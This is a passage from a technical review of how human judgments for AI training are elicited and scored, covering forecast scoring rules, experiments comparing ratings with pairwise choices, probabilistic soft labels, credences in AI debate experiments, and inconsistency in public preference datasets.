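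McAndrew and colleagues collected forecasts of 12 national totals of cases and deaths from 68 Metaculus members and 323 Good Judgment Open members, and compared them with forecasts from 46 computational models. Individual people were slightly less accurate on average than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as accurate as the combined model forecast. Adding human forecasts to the model forecasts improved predictions of cases with some methods of filling in missing forecasts, but did not improve predictions of deaths. At the cut-off date, the average person was missing forecasts for 71 percent of the totals, compared with 34 percent for the average model.

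These results show that volunteers can produce useful distributions with such tools, but not which interface is better, because people chose their own site. Activity on a site can also be very uneven. In Orr's *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), 39 Metaculus users made 401 usable forecasts of when a COVID-19 wave would peak, an average of ten each, but the median user made three.

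### A narrow miss against a wide hit

McAndrew and colleagues scored ranges with the interval score, the general form of the score in the house-price example. For a range from l to u and a true value y,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range. A 90 percent range has an α of 0.1, so each unit of a miss costs 20, while for a 50 percent range each unit costs only 4.

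Suppose two forecasters give 90 percent ranges for weekly deaths, one from 4,800 to 5,200 and the other from 3,000 to 7,000. The true figure is 5,250. The narrow range misses by 50 and scores 400 + 20 × 50 = 1,400. The wide range contains the truth but scores 4,000, which is worse because lower scores are better. The narrow range would have the worse score if the true figure were above 5,380, or above 6,100 if both were 50 percent ranges. A developer who collects ranges without a stated probability has no value for α and cannot calculate the score.

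When a forecaster gives several ranges and a median m, the weighted interval score combines them:

weighted score = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (number of ranges + ½)

Multiplying by α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so a miss in any range adds the distance between the outcome and the range to the score. It also makes each unit of width add more to the score in ranges that should contain the truth less often. If both forecasters in the example gave a median of 5,000, the narrow forecast scores 130 and the wide one about 217.

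### Errors in quantile forecasts

A quantile question fixes the probability and asks for the value, such as the exchange rate that the actual rate has a 25 percent chance of falling at or below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared this format with bins in a study of 1,147 people recruited online. Participants answered some of the same questions in both formats, in random order. The quantile format used five probabilities (5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent), and the other format used five bins.

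Good forecasters were much easier to identify when people gave quantiles than when they used bins. People's accuracy scores in the first survey correlated with their scores in the fifth at 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66 percent of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys with quantiles, and 17 percent with bins.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. Zhu and colleagues used a different accuracy score for each format. In their simulations, the scores for bins were close together when the outcome was unsurprising, and when it was surprising, only poor forecasters who had put a high probability on an unlikely bin could get a perfect score. Confusion could also add to the advantage, because someone who misreads the quantile form in every survey will consistently do badly. The study therefore supports using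 quantiles to find good forecasters, but not to get more accurate answers from a given person.

Some participants showed clear signs of confusion about quantiles. A sensible set of answers for the price of a dollar in roubles might be 84, 88, 91, 94 and 99. Some participants gave values in descending order, as if they had read "this value or less" as "this value or more". Others gave values that rose and then fell, such as 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5, perhaps because they were entering probabilities. The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and signs of poor comprehension with quantiles than with bins. Sorting the values fixes a reversed answer, but nothing can recover the belief behind one that rises and then falls, so software should check that the values are in ascending order before accepting the answer.

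Out-of-order quantiles also occur in forecasts that mostly come from computer models. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) discarded forecasts with this fault from a public collection of COVID-19 predictions.

Other mistakes show up only when forecasters explain themselves. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score forecasters' written explanations on sixty patterns. For a study that used quantiles, they extended the definition of forecaster error to include values that were out of order or in the wrong units, such as thousands entered as millions. They counted a forecast as inconsistent if the spread of its quantiles didn't match the uncertainty in the explanation, for example, if a forecaster wrote that the price could go almost anywhere but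 gave quartiles of 90 and 91.

These definitions list the mistakes to look for but don't show how common each one is. When forecasts were single probabilities, the language model found errors in translating a reason into a forecast in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But its counts depended heavily on its own response format. When Karvetski and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, it found clear evidence of inconsistency in 497 of 500 reasons and clear evidence of error in 473. A developer who uses an LLM judge to screen for such mistakes should check a sample by hand.

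### Practised volunteers

Tournament forecasters differ from most people who rate AI outputs. They volunteer and choose which questions to answer, and many stay for years. Friedman and colleagues included only people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The Good Judgment Project gave some participants an hour of training in probability. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that training and teamwork together reduced overconfidence to 1 percent. By comparison, football fans in the laboratory had overstated their chances by 23 percentage points. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open show forecasters the crowd's current view immediately and email them a score once the outcome is known.

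Raters of AI outputs rarely get such feedback. The tournament results, like the laboratory results, apply most directly to judgments that somebody can check. For new raters with little training, the errors in Zhu and colleagues' study are probably a better guide than the accuracy of the established platforms.

### Ratings of forecasters' reasons

In the final season of the IARPA tournament, forecasters did a task similar to rating AI outputs. They rated the usefulness of other people's written reasons for their forecasts from 1 to 5, without seeing the probabilities. Karvetski and colleagues compared 58,104 of these ratings with the actual outcomes. A reason's average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast but at 0.62 with the square root of its length, even though length had almost no relation to accuracy.

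Luck limits the first correlation, because an event sensibly forecast at 10 percent still happens one time in ten. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over at least ten reasons per forecaster, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40. Luck explains only part of the low correlation, though, because a score built from the language model's sixty patterns reached 0.23 for single forecasts of the same set. In the later study with quantiles, where people rated how helpful each reason was, the ratings had a higher correlation with accuracy than in the first study, at 0.19, slightly above that of the language model's score.

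Karvetski and colleagues also merged the five steps into fewer categories. The average correlation between two raters fell from 0.33 with five steps to 0.26 with three and 0.15 with two, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and 0.12. The two-category version split the scale between 3 and 4, so two raters who had chosen 3 and 4 now disagreed completely. The raters had all used five steps, and people given only two options might have agreed more or less than this.

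## Annotation experiments: the same material judged in different formats

Most experiments that compare ratings with pairwise choices of AI outputs change both the form of the answer and the number of outputs that raters see at once. A few change only one of these, and they help explain why ratings and choices of the same material often disagree.

### Ratings and choices of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of ratings and pairwise choices for training language models. Alpaca-7B, an early open model that follows instructions, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Crowd workers judged 500 pairs of these answers. One group of 13 workers saw a single answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged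 each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats.

Ratings imply a choice between two answers, since an answer rated 5 is preferred to one rated 4. The choice implied by people's ratings differed from their direct choice in 59.4 percent of pairs, and the figure for GPT-3.5 was 58 percent. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) The table sorts the pairs by outcome.

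| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In 41.5 percent of pairs, human annotators' responses produced a winner in both formats, but in about a third of those pairs the two formats favoured opposite answers. Three quarters of the inconsistency came from pairs that were tied in only one format.

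Many of these ties probably come from the design of the forms. The workers rated about 80 percent of the answers above 4 and gave a large share the maximum of 7, so two good answers often couldn't be separated on the scale. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.6 and 6.4 counted as a tie. The choice form reduced ties by telling workers to use the "equal" option sparingly. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time, so a tie in this format didn't mean that it had rated the answers as equal.

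The two human formats agreed in 40.6 percent of pairs. With these shares of ties and winners, they would agree in 33.1 percent by chance, so

kappa = (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331) = 0.11

This is very low. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 0.06.

### Disagreement without a change of format

These figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the format, because two groups using the same format also disagree, and people who judge the same answers twice don't fully agree with themselves. Repeated judgments by the same people in one format would settle the question, but the experiment didn't collect any.

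The data contain a partial substitute. Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth worker's choice on each pair with the majority of the other three. They gave one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one side called a tie, and the average was 62.7 percent. The same scoring applied to the two formats gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 percent. Disagreement between ratings and choices was therefore about as large as disagreement between the fourth worker and the other three within the choice format.

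The format may still have had some effect. Each format's verdict combined three workers, and combined verdicts should agree with each other more often than a single worker agrees with a group. If the format had no effect, the 63.1 percent agreement should therefore have been somewhat higher. But random label noise and ties probably account for most of the headline figure of 59 percent.

The rating gaps are consistent with noise causing the disagreements between formats, because noise reverses close pairs more easily than distant ones. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats favoured the same answer and 1.28 points when they favoured opposite answers. But a difference in what raters attend to under each format would also matter most in close pairs, so the gaps can't rule it out.

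Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which raters saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. For 58 percent of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different order than separate ratings did. Raters gave ratings both times, so only what they saw had changed. Seeing two answers together could therefore account for nearly all of the inconsistency between ratings and choices, although two rounds of separate ratings might also disagree on more than half of the pairs. The study doesn't compare the side-by-side ratings with the direct choices, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of answering in a different form.

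### Raters' explanations

To find out what raters attended to, the researchers collected their written explanations of how they judged answers to 50 instructions. In one case, Alpaca had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people peeling something. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who chose between the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them wrote that the shorter one was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers separately gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5 points and the longer one 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the longer one broke so many of the rules.

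Raters who saw one answer seem to have checked it against the instruction, while those who saw two looked for a difference between them. This resembles the earlier finding that people who saw two music dictionaries together gave more weight to the number of entries. But the example is weak evidence of a general pattern. The paper's abstract describes a contrary case, in which raters rewarded dense answers and people choosing between two answers preferred accurate ones. The explanations show that people can apply different criteria in the two formats, but not how often they do so or which criteria they tend to use in each.

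### Models trained and judged in each format

Format differences matter more if they carry over to trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-64. Judges then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, both by choosing between them directly and by rating them separately. A tie counted as half a win.

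When people judged by choice, random Alpaca answers won 33.9 percent of the time. The answers selected by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2 percent, and those selected by the choice-trained one won 45.1 percent. When people judged by ratings, the ratings-trained model did better, gaining 5.0 points over random answers compared with 4.3 for the choice-trained one. The researchers repeated the test with other training methods and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the choice-trained system's lead in percentage points, and a minus sign means the ratings-trained system did better.

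| Training method | Judge | Lead when judged by choices | Lead when judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, Alpaca reward models | People | 5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best-of-64, smaller RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to choices before training | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca retrained on the selected answers | GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, each evaluation format favoured the system trained on the same format. With 553 instructions, the standard error is about 2 points for a win rate and about 3 for the difference between two independent win rates. The human lead of 5.9 points is therefore about twice its standard error, and the lead of 0.7 could easily be chance. The main evidence for the effect is that the pattern repeats across rows, but the rows are not independent because they share instructions and training judgments.

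Both reward models in the third row learned from choices with the same loss, so the difference between squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss can't have caused the pattern. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the response format from the effect of what the judge saw, because GPT-3.5 saw two answers when choosing and one when rating, in both training and evaluation. People also supplied none of the training judgments. When they chose between answers, they preferred those selected by a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's choices.

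A developer who tests whether ratings or choices are better training data should therefore evaluate the resulting models in both formats. Evaluating them only by choices could make choices look like better training data than they are.

### The same people in both formats

Different people used each format in Bansal's experiment, so differences between the people added to the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed this problem by having the same 33 students on a computer science course at the University of Birmingham use both formats. They judged 720 pairs of answers from a public dataset by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one session, a student rated single answers from 1 to 5. In another, the student saw both answers and marked one as a little better or much better, or neither as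 better. Two students judged each pair. The kappa in the table counts opposite verdicts as a larger disagreement than a tie against a winner.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, with ratings turned into choices | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, with graded comparisons | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, in both formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

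These students agreed with their own judgments in the other format at least as well as they agreed with another person in the same format. A similar weighted kappa for Bansal's two groups of workers is only about 0.2, but that study used different answers and raters, so the difference in agreement can't all be attributed to having the same students judge in both formats.

The table also shows no sign that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev got the same result with the full scores, where kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons. Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect better agreement, but Dsouza and Kovatchev did not find it in this experiment.

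Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the two formats may measure different things, because students who judged the same answers in both formats agreed with themselves only moderately. This doesn't follow unless we know how well the students would have agreed with themselves using one format twice, since a student whose ratings vary from week to week will also appear to disagree across formats.

They also argued that an item's difficulty depends more on the format than on the item itself. They called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart, which happened for about 10 percent of the ratings and 13 percent of the comparisons. Most items that were ambiguous in one format were not ambiguous in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

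But two judgments per item are too few to identify the difficult ones. If 40 percent of items were equally difficult in both formats, and two raters disagreed strongly on a quarter of these each time, about 10 percent of items would count as ambiguous in each format. The overlap would then be 0.25, as observed, even if the format had no effect. More raters per item would show whether the same items are difficult in both formats.

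Pooling the judgments is a better test, and it suggests that the format has a small effect. Each pair of answers has two ratings-based scores and two comparisons, so four of the six possible pairings of judgments match a score with a comparison. If the formats measured very different things, agreement should have fallen when the researchers combined them, but it was 0.45 for the combined data and 0.44 for the comparisons alone. In two of the four cross-format pairings, the same person made both judgments, which raises the combined figure somewhat.

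### Marking errors in one translation or two

Machine translation offers the clearest separation of seeing from answering. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations in three ways:

- They saw one translation and marked each error, its category and whether it was major or minor. The researchers converted these marks into a score.
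- They saw two translations of the same text and marked the errors in both.
- They saw two translations and made a graded comparison on a five-point scale, without marking errors.

The same three translators judged each translation with all three methods. The first and second methods differ only in what the translators saw, and the second and third differ only in how they answered. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters.

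| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, graded comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

For German, agreement rose when translators saw two translations and fell back when they stopped marking errors, while for English it hardly changed. Any benefit came from seeing the translations together, and the graded comparison added nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that a single verdict is harder to give consistently because it requires weighing both accuracy and style. They acknowledge that the gains in agreement were not significant for these experts.

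When only the view or only the form of the answer changed, the two methods ordered about 63 percent of the translation pairs the same way, counting ties. When both changed, the figure fell to 55 percent. As in the other experiments, no translator repeated a method, so some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the method had stayed the same. Still, the drop suggests that the view and the form of the answer each had some effect.

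The difference was much clearer in the errors that translators marked. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, and a fair evaluation should penalise both. Translators marked such errors in the same place 27 percent of the time when they saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, and 68 percent of the time when they saw the two together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent.

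Seeing the two translations together probably explains only part of this improvement. Consistency also rose by 20 points for Chinese and 18 for German for pairs of systems that the translators had never seen side by side. Song and colleagues think making comparisons may have refined the translators' standards. Timing may also have contributed, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 for another purpose and did the side-by-side work in 2024. Subtracting the general improvement leaves about 21 points for Chinese and 16 for German that probably come from direct comparison.

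Seeing a second translation also led translators to mark more major accuracy errors in the Chinese texts. Some of the increase came from reclassifying terminology or style errors, but a check of 50 passages from one system found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw its translation alone. The German translations did not show this increase.

Despite these differences, the three methods ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order, and the exception was not significant. The choice of competitor also had little effect on a system's own score. For example, one version of GPT-4 scored −0.29 next to one competitor and −0.31 next to another. Song and colleagues estimate that graded comparisons cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. A developer who only wants to know which system is better can therefore save money with graded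 comparisons, but side-by-side error marking is better for finding out what is wrong with the outputs.

### The same answers in text and audio

Presentation can change preferences even when raters answer in the same form and see or hear both items. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) used software to read aloud 100 pairs of answers from the PRISM dataset. They randomly assigned people to read or hear the answers, one after the other in both cases. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't display the number, then chose the better one or called a tie. The analysis included 94 people, about nine for each answer in each medium.

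A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, and the difference was not significant. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. By the usual formula for the reliability of averages, reaching 0.90 would take 29 readers or 20 listeners. These results are close to the agreement *Baby Bear* found for slider ratings of conversations, and they apply to everyday questions with no offensive content.

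Although both media were about equally reliable, the average ratings of readers and listeners favoured the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs. Some of the other pairs were probably so close that two panels of readers would have disagreed about them too. The reliability of 0.74 is also weaker evidence of consistent winners than it seems, because it includes differences between answers to different prompts, while picking a winner depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt. But noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the effect of the medium varied significantly from prompt to prompt. Developers who turn text preferences into training data for voice assistants therefore can't assume that listeners share those preferences.

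An answer one standard deviation longer scored 4.9 points higher with readers and 3.5 points higher with listeners, perhaps because listeners can't see how long an answer is or skim it. Readers and listeners both rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Randomising the order cancels this shift in the average over many raters, but it increases the disagreement between them.

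The experiment also compared each person's slider ratings with their choices. Readers who picked a winner had rated the two answers 42 points apart on average, while readers who called a tie had rated them 3 points apart. Listeners who picked a winner had rated the answers only 28 points apart on average. A developer who turns ratings into choices by ignoring gaps below, say, 25 points would therefore discard more real preferences from listeners than from readers. Participants chose immediately after rating, so they could easily match their choices to their ratings. Independent ratings and choices would probably agree less.

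For text, agreement between raters was almost the same with sliders (alpha = 0.23) as with choices (0.22). For audio, it was higher with sliders (0.32 against 0.16). The comparison is slightly biased towards sliders, because raters using them can agree about which prompts received good answers overall, whereas raters making choices can agree only about the difference within a pair.

Broukhim and colleagues found a cheap way to use an LLM judge to decide how many raters each pair needs. People agreed more with one another when the judge gave the two answers very different ratings. For these pairs, one person's ratings matched the whole panel's verdict about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the pairs that the judge rated most alike. The researchers suggest using two raters for text pairs that the judge rates more than 23 points apart, and three for the rest.

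### Probabilities from each annotator

Another way to get more from each judgment is to ask for probabilities instead of a single label. Developers often estimate how uncertain a label is by asking many people for one label each and counting the answers. If 41 of 51 people label a blurry picture "truck", the label becomes 80 percent truck. Counting can miss doubt that everyone shares. If every annotator thinks the picture is 51 percent likely to show a truck and 49 percent likely to show a car, they will all answer "truck" and the label will become 100 percent truck.

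Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people for the probabilities directly. The researchers chose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small, blurry photographs in ten categories. Other researchers had already collected about 51 single labels per image, and the chosen images were mostly ones that these earlier annotators had disagreed on. About six new annotators judged each image. Each gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category with its probability, and ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show. Collins and her colleagues then spread the remaining probability over the categories that the annotator had not ruled out.

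Annotators in both collections saw one image at a time, so seeing items together can't explain any difference between the results. However, the people who gave single labels had to meet an accuracy standard, while most of those who gave probabilities did not have to. The instructions for probabilities also asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, so their answers reflect both their own doubt and how much they expected others to disagree.

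The researchers trained image classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on held-back images. The loss in the table is lower when a classifier's probabilities are closer to the labels from the 51 people. The times for the first three rows of probability data are estimates, made by dividing the total time equally among the five things annotators entered.

| Labels used for training | People per image | Total time per image | Loss |
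|---|---|---|---|
| Two likeliest categories, no probabilities | 6 | 77 s | 1.300 |
| Likeliest category with its probability | 6 | 77 s | 1.320 |
| Two likeliest categories with probabilities | 6 | 154 s | 1.287 |
| The same, plus impossible categories | 6 | 192 s | 1.281 |
| One category each | 51 | 92 s | 1.293 |

Six people giving probabilities produced classifiers about as good as 51 people giving single labels. But an annotator took 32 seconds to give a full set of probabilities, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single label, so the six people needed about twice as much time in total. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear once time is counted.

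The advantage of probabilities was largest when few people annotated each image. With one annotator per image, classifiers trained on probabilities had a loss of 12.6 on images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifiers, compared with 19.2 for those trained on single labels. With two annotators, the losses were 11.6 and 14.2. Developers who hire doctors or lawyers to judge AI outputs often have few annotators too, because they are limited more by the number of experts than by the time each expert spends.

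It's less clear that the probabilities themselves helped. Selecting the two most likely categories without giving probabilities, a format close to a response set, gave most of the benefit in this experiment and took less than half the time. Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities improved the classifiers, but the differences between the first four rows are all smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, which is between 0.06 and 0.10.

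Probabilities are more likely to be worth collecting for long AI answers than for images, although this experiment didn't test that. Someone can recognise a photograph in two seconds, so asking for probabilities makes the task take many times longer. If a rater needs two minutes to read an answer, spending another 30 seconds on probabilities increases the total rating time by a quarter, while hiring a second rater doubles it.

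### Confidence and alternatives

A later study helps to explain why naming a second category was so useful. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, analyse a training label that combines one chosen category with some extra information:

training label = λ × (chosen category) + (1 − λ) × (extra information)

They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far this label is from the true probabilities. The divergence has two parts. The first depends on whether the label gives the chosen category the right probability, and a developer can adjust that probability through λ. The second depends only on how well the extra information divides the remaining probability among the other categories.

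Suppose a blurry picture has a 60 percent chance of being a truck, a 30 percent chance of being a car and a 10 percent chance of being a ship. One annotator says "truck, 60 percent", which is exactly right. If the developer spreads the other 40 percent evenly over the nine remaining categories, the distance is 0.65. Another annotator says "truck, or else a car or a ship" and gives no probabilities. If the developer guesses 80 percent for the truck and 10 percent for each alternative, the distance is only 0.16, even though the guess for the truck is 20 percentage points too high.

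Sugiyama and Uchida conclude that extra information should describe the categories the annotator did not choose. In their experiments, adding the one or two most likely alternatives improved classifiers even when λ was the same for every image. They note that annotators often find it hard to give exact probabilities. Confidence is still useful, because the best λ depends on the probability of the chosen category.

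For many judgments of AI outputs, their theory implies that raters should report their confidence rather than name alternatives. A pairwise choice without ties has only one alternative, which gets all the remaining probability, so confidence is the only useful thing left to ask for. Naming alternatives helps when raters choose among several options, such as ten kinds of policy violation.

### Credences from judges of AI debates

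People have also given probabilities while judging arguments about difficult questions. In a debate experiment, two debaters defend opposite answers and a judge who doesn't know the truth decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser defends a single answer that is wrong half the time. The questions have correct answers, so researchers can score the judge's credences, the probabilities the judge gives to each answer.

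Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Judges gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and decided when to stop. Their final score was

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

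A judge loses 0.15 points for assigning 90 percent to the correct answer, 1 point for assigning it 50 percent, and 3.32 points for assigning it 10 percent. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest reporting. It also helps judges decide when to keep reading. For a well-calibrated judge, going from 80 to 85 percent certainty improves the expected score by 0.11, which is enough to justify another round. Going from 95 to 96 percent improves it by only 0.04, so the judge should stop.

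Judges used the probability format sensibly. Before hearing any arguments, they gave probabilities between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates, as people with no information should. Afterwards, they favoured the correct answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Their final probabilities in debates were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident near certainty. These judges could see the score they would get for either outcome, and they learned the correct answer after each debate. Ordinary raters of AI outputs usually lack this help and would probably do worse.

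Probabilities also give the debaters a finer signal than a verdict does. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Raising that probability from 60 to 80 percent added 0.42 points to the debater's score, though the judge would have picked the same winner either way.

Later experiments used AI debaters, and the judges' calibration depended heavily on what the judges had read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the judges started out worse than that and were only slightly better after a debate. After a consultancy, the most confident judges were often wrong. The response format was the same in both conditions, so the decline came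 from hearing only one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar contrast for 21 selected judges, whose accuracy and calibration varied less from person to person in debates than in consultancies.

The distinction between seeing one item and seeing two also applies to these results. A rater who reads a single persuasive but false answer may report high confidence in it. Showing the rater an opposing argument can correct this mistake, but asking for a probability doesn't.

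*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments about scientific and technological developments. People picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy had no significant effect. Initial accuracy was below 50 percent partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Judgments made with high confidence after the debate were more often correct, and people who started with low confidence benefited more. A weighted vote was the most accurate way to combine several judges' answers, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

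None of these debate experiments randomly assigned judges to give either a credence or a plain choice. They show that people can report useful credences about AI-written arguments, but not that asking for credences improves their judgments.

The wording of the confidence question also limits what researchers can calculate. Carro and colleagues defined 0 as "not at all confident" and 100 as "extremely confident". Someone guessing between two answers has a 50 percent chance of being right but might reasonably enter 0. Researchers can use such ratings to rank judgments by confidence, but a Brier score computed from them would penalise an honest guess as if it were a firm belief in the other answer. A developer who wants to check calibration should ask for the probability that the chosen answer is correct, on a scale from 50 to 100 percent.

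## Existing preference datasets: how steady the recorded ratings are

Public preference datasets hold hundreds of thousands of judgments of AI outputs, and researchers can search them for contradictions without hiring new raters. Because the original raters were not randomly assigned to response formats, a reanalysis can show how steady their answers were in the format they used, but not whether another format would have made them steadier.

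### Similar items scored by the same person

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases in which one person gave very different scores to nearly the same thing. The first was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 68,371 ratings of AI answers from 1,500 people. Raters used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The second came from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

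Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent). One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

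The 15-point threshold was chosen because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because if the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation, however large that deviation is.

### Pairs that ought to get different scores

Many of the inconsistent pairs contained different answers. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, a person scored two different answers differently, as raters should if one is better. The paper doesn't report how many identical answers received similar scores, so readers can't calculate an inconsistency rate for repeated answers from its figures.

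Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs. This figure probably comes from a much larger pool, described in an appendix, of 43,933 pairs with an inconsistency rate of 54.9 percent. PRISM participants rated two to four answers to nearly every prompt, so a pool that large must consist mainly of pairs of ordinary competing answers.

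The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar prompts in this dataset are probably versions meant to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues judged four of the seven pairs unequal. For example, one request for a story about cruelty to a cat was more graphic than the other. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also considered worse.

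The three pairs that they judged equivalent are a better test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average score (48.2 and 49.3), although 22 percent of people scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences largely cancel out in the average, as random label noise does. But two requests for help in running a nuclear reactor past its safety limits averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and that gap would remain with more raters. The wording may have caused it, or people may reasonably have found one request more dangerous.

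### Four explanations for an unsteady score

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, into four categories. The first is non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. The second is constructed preferences, which people form while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, as in the classic experiments where people chose one option but put a higher price on the other. The other two are measurement artefacts, such as misreading the task, and genuine preferences that have not yet settled.

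| Category | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | An answer that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen raters |
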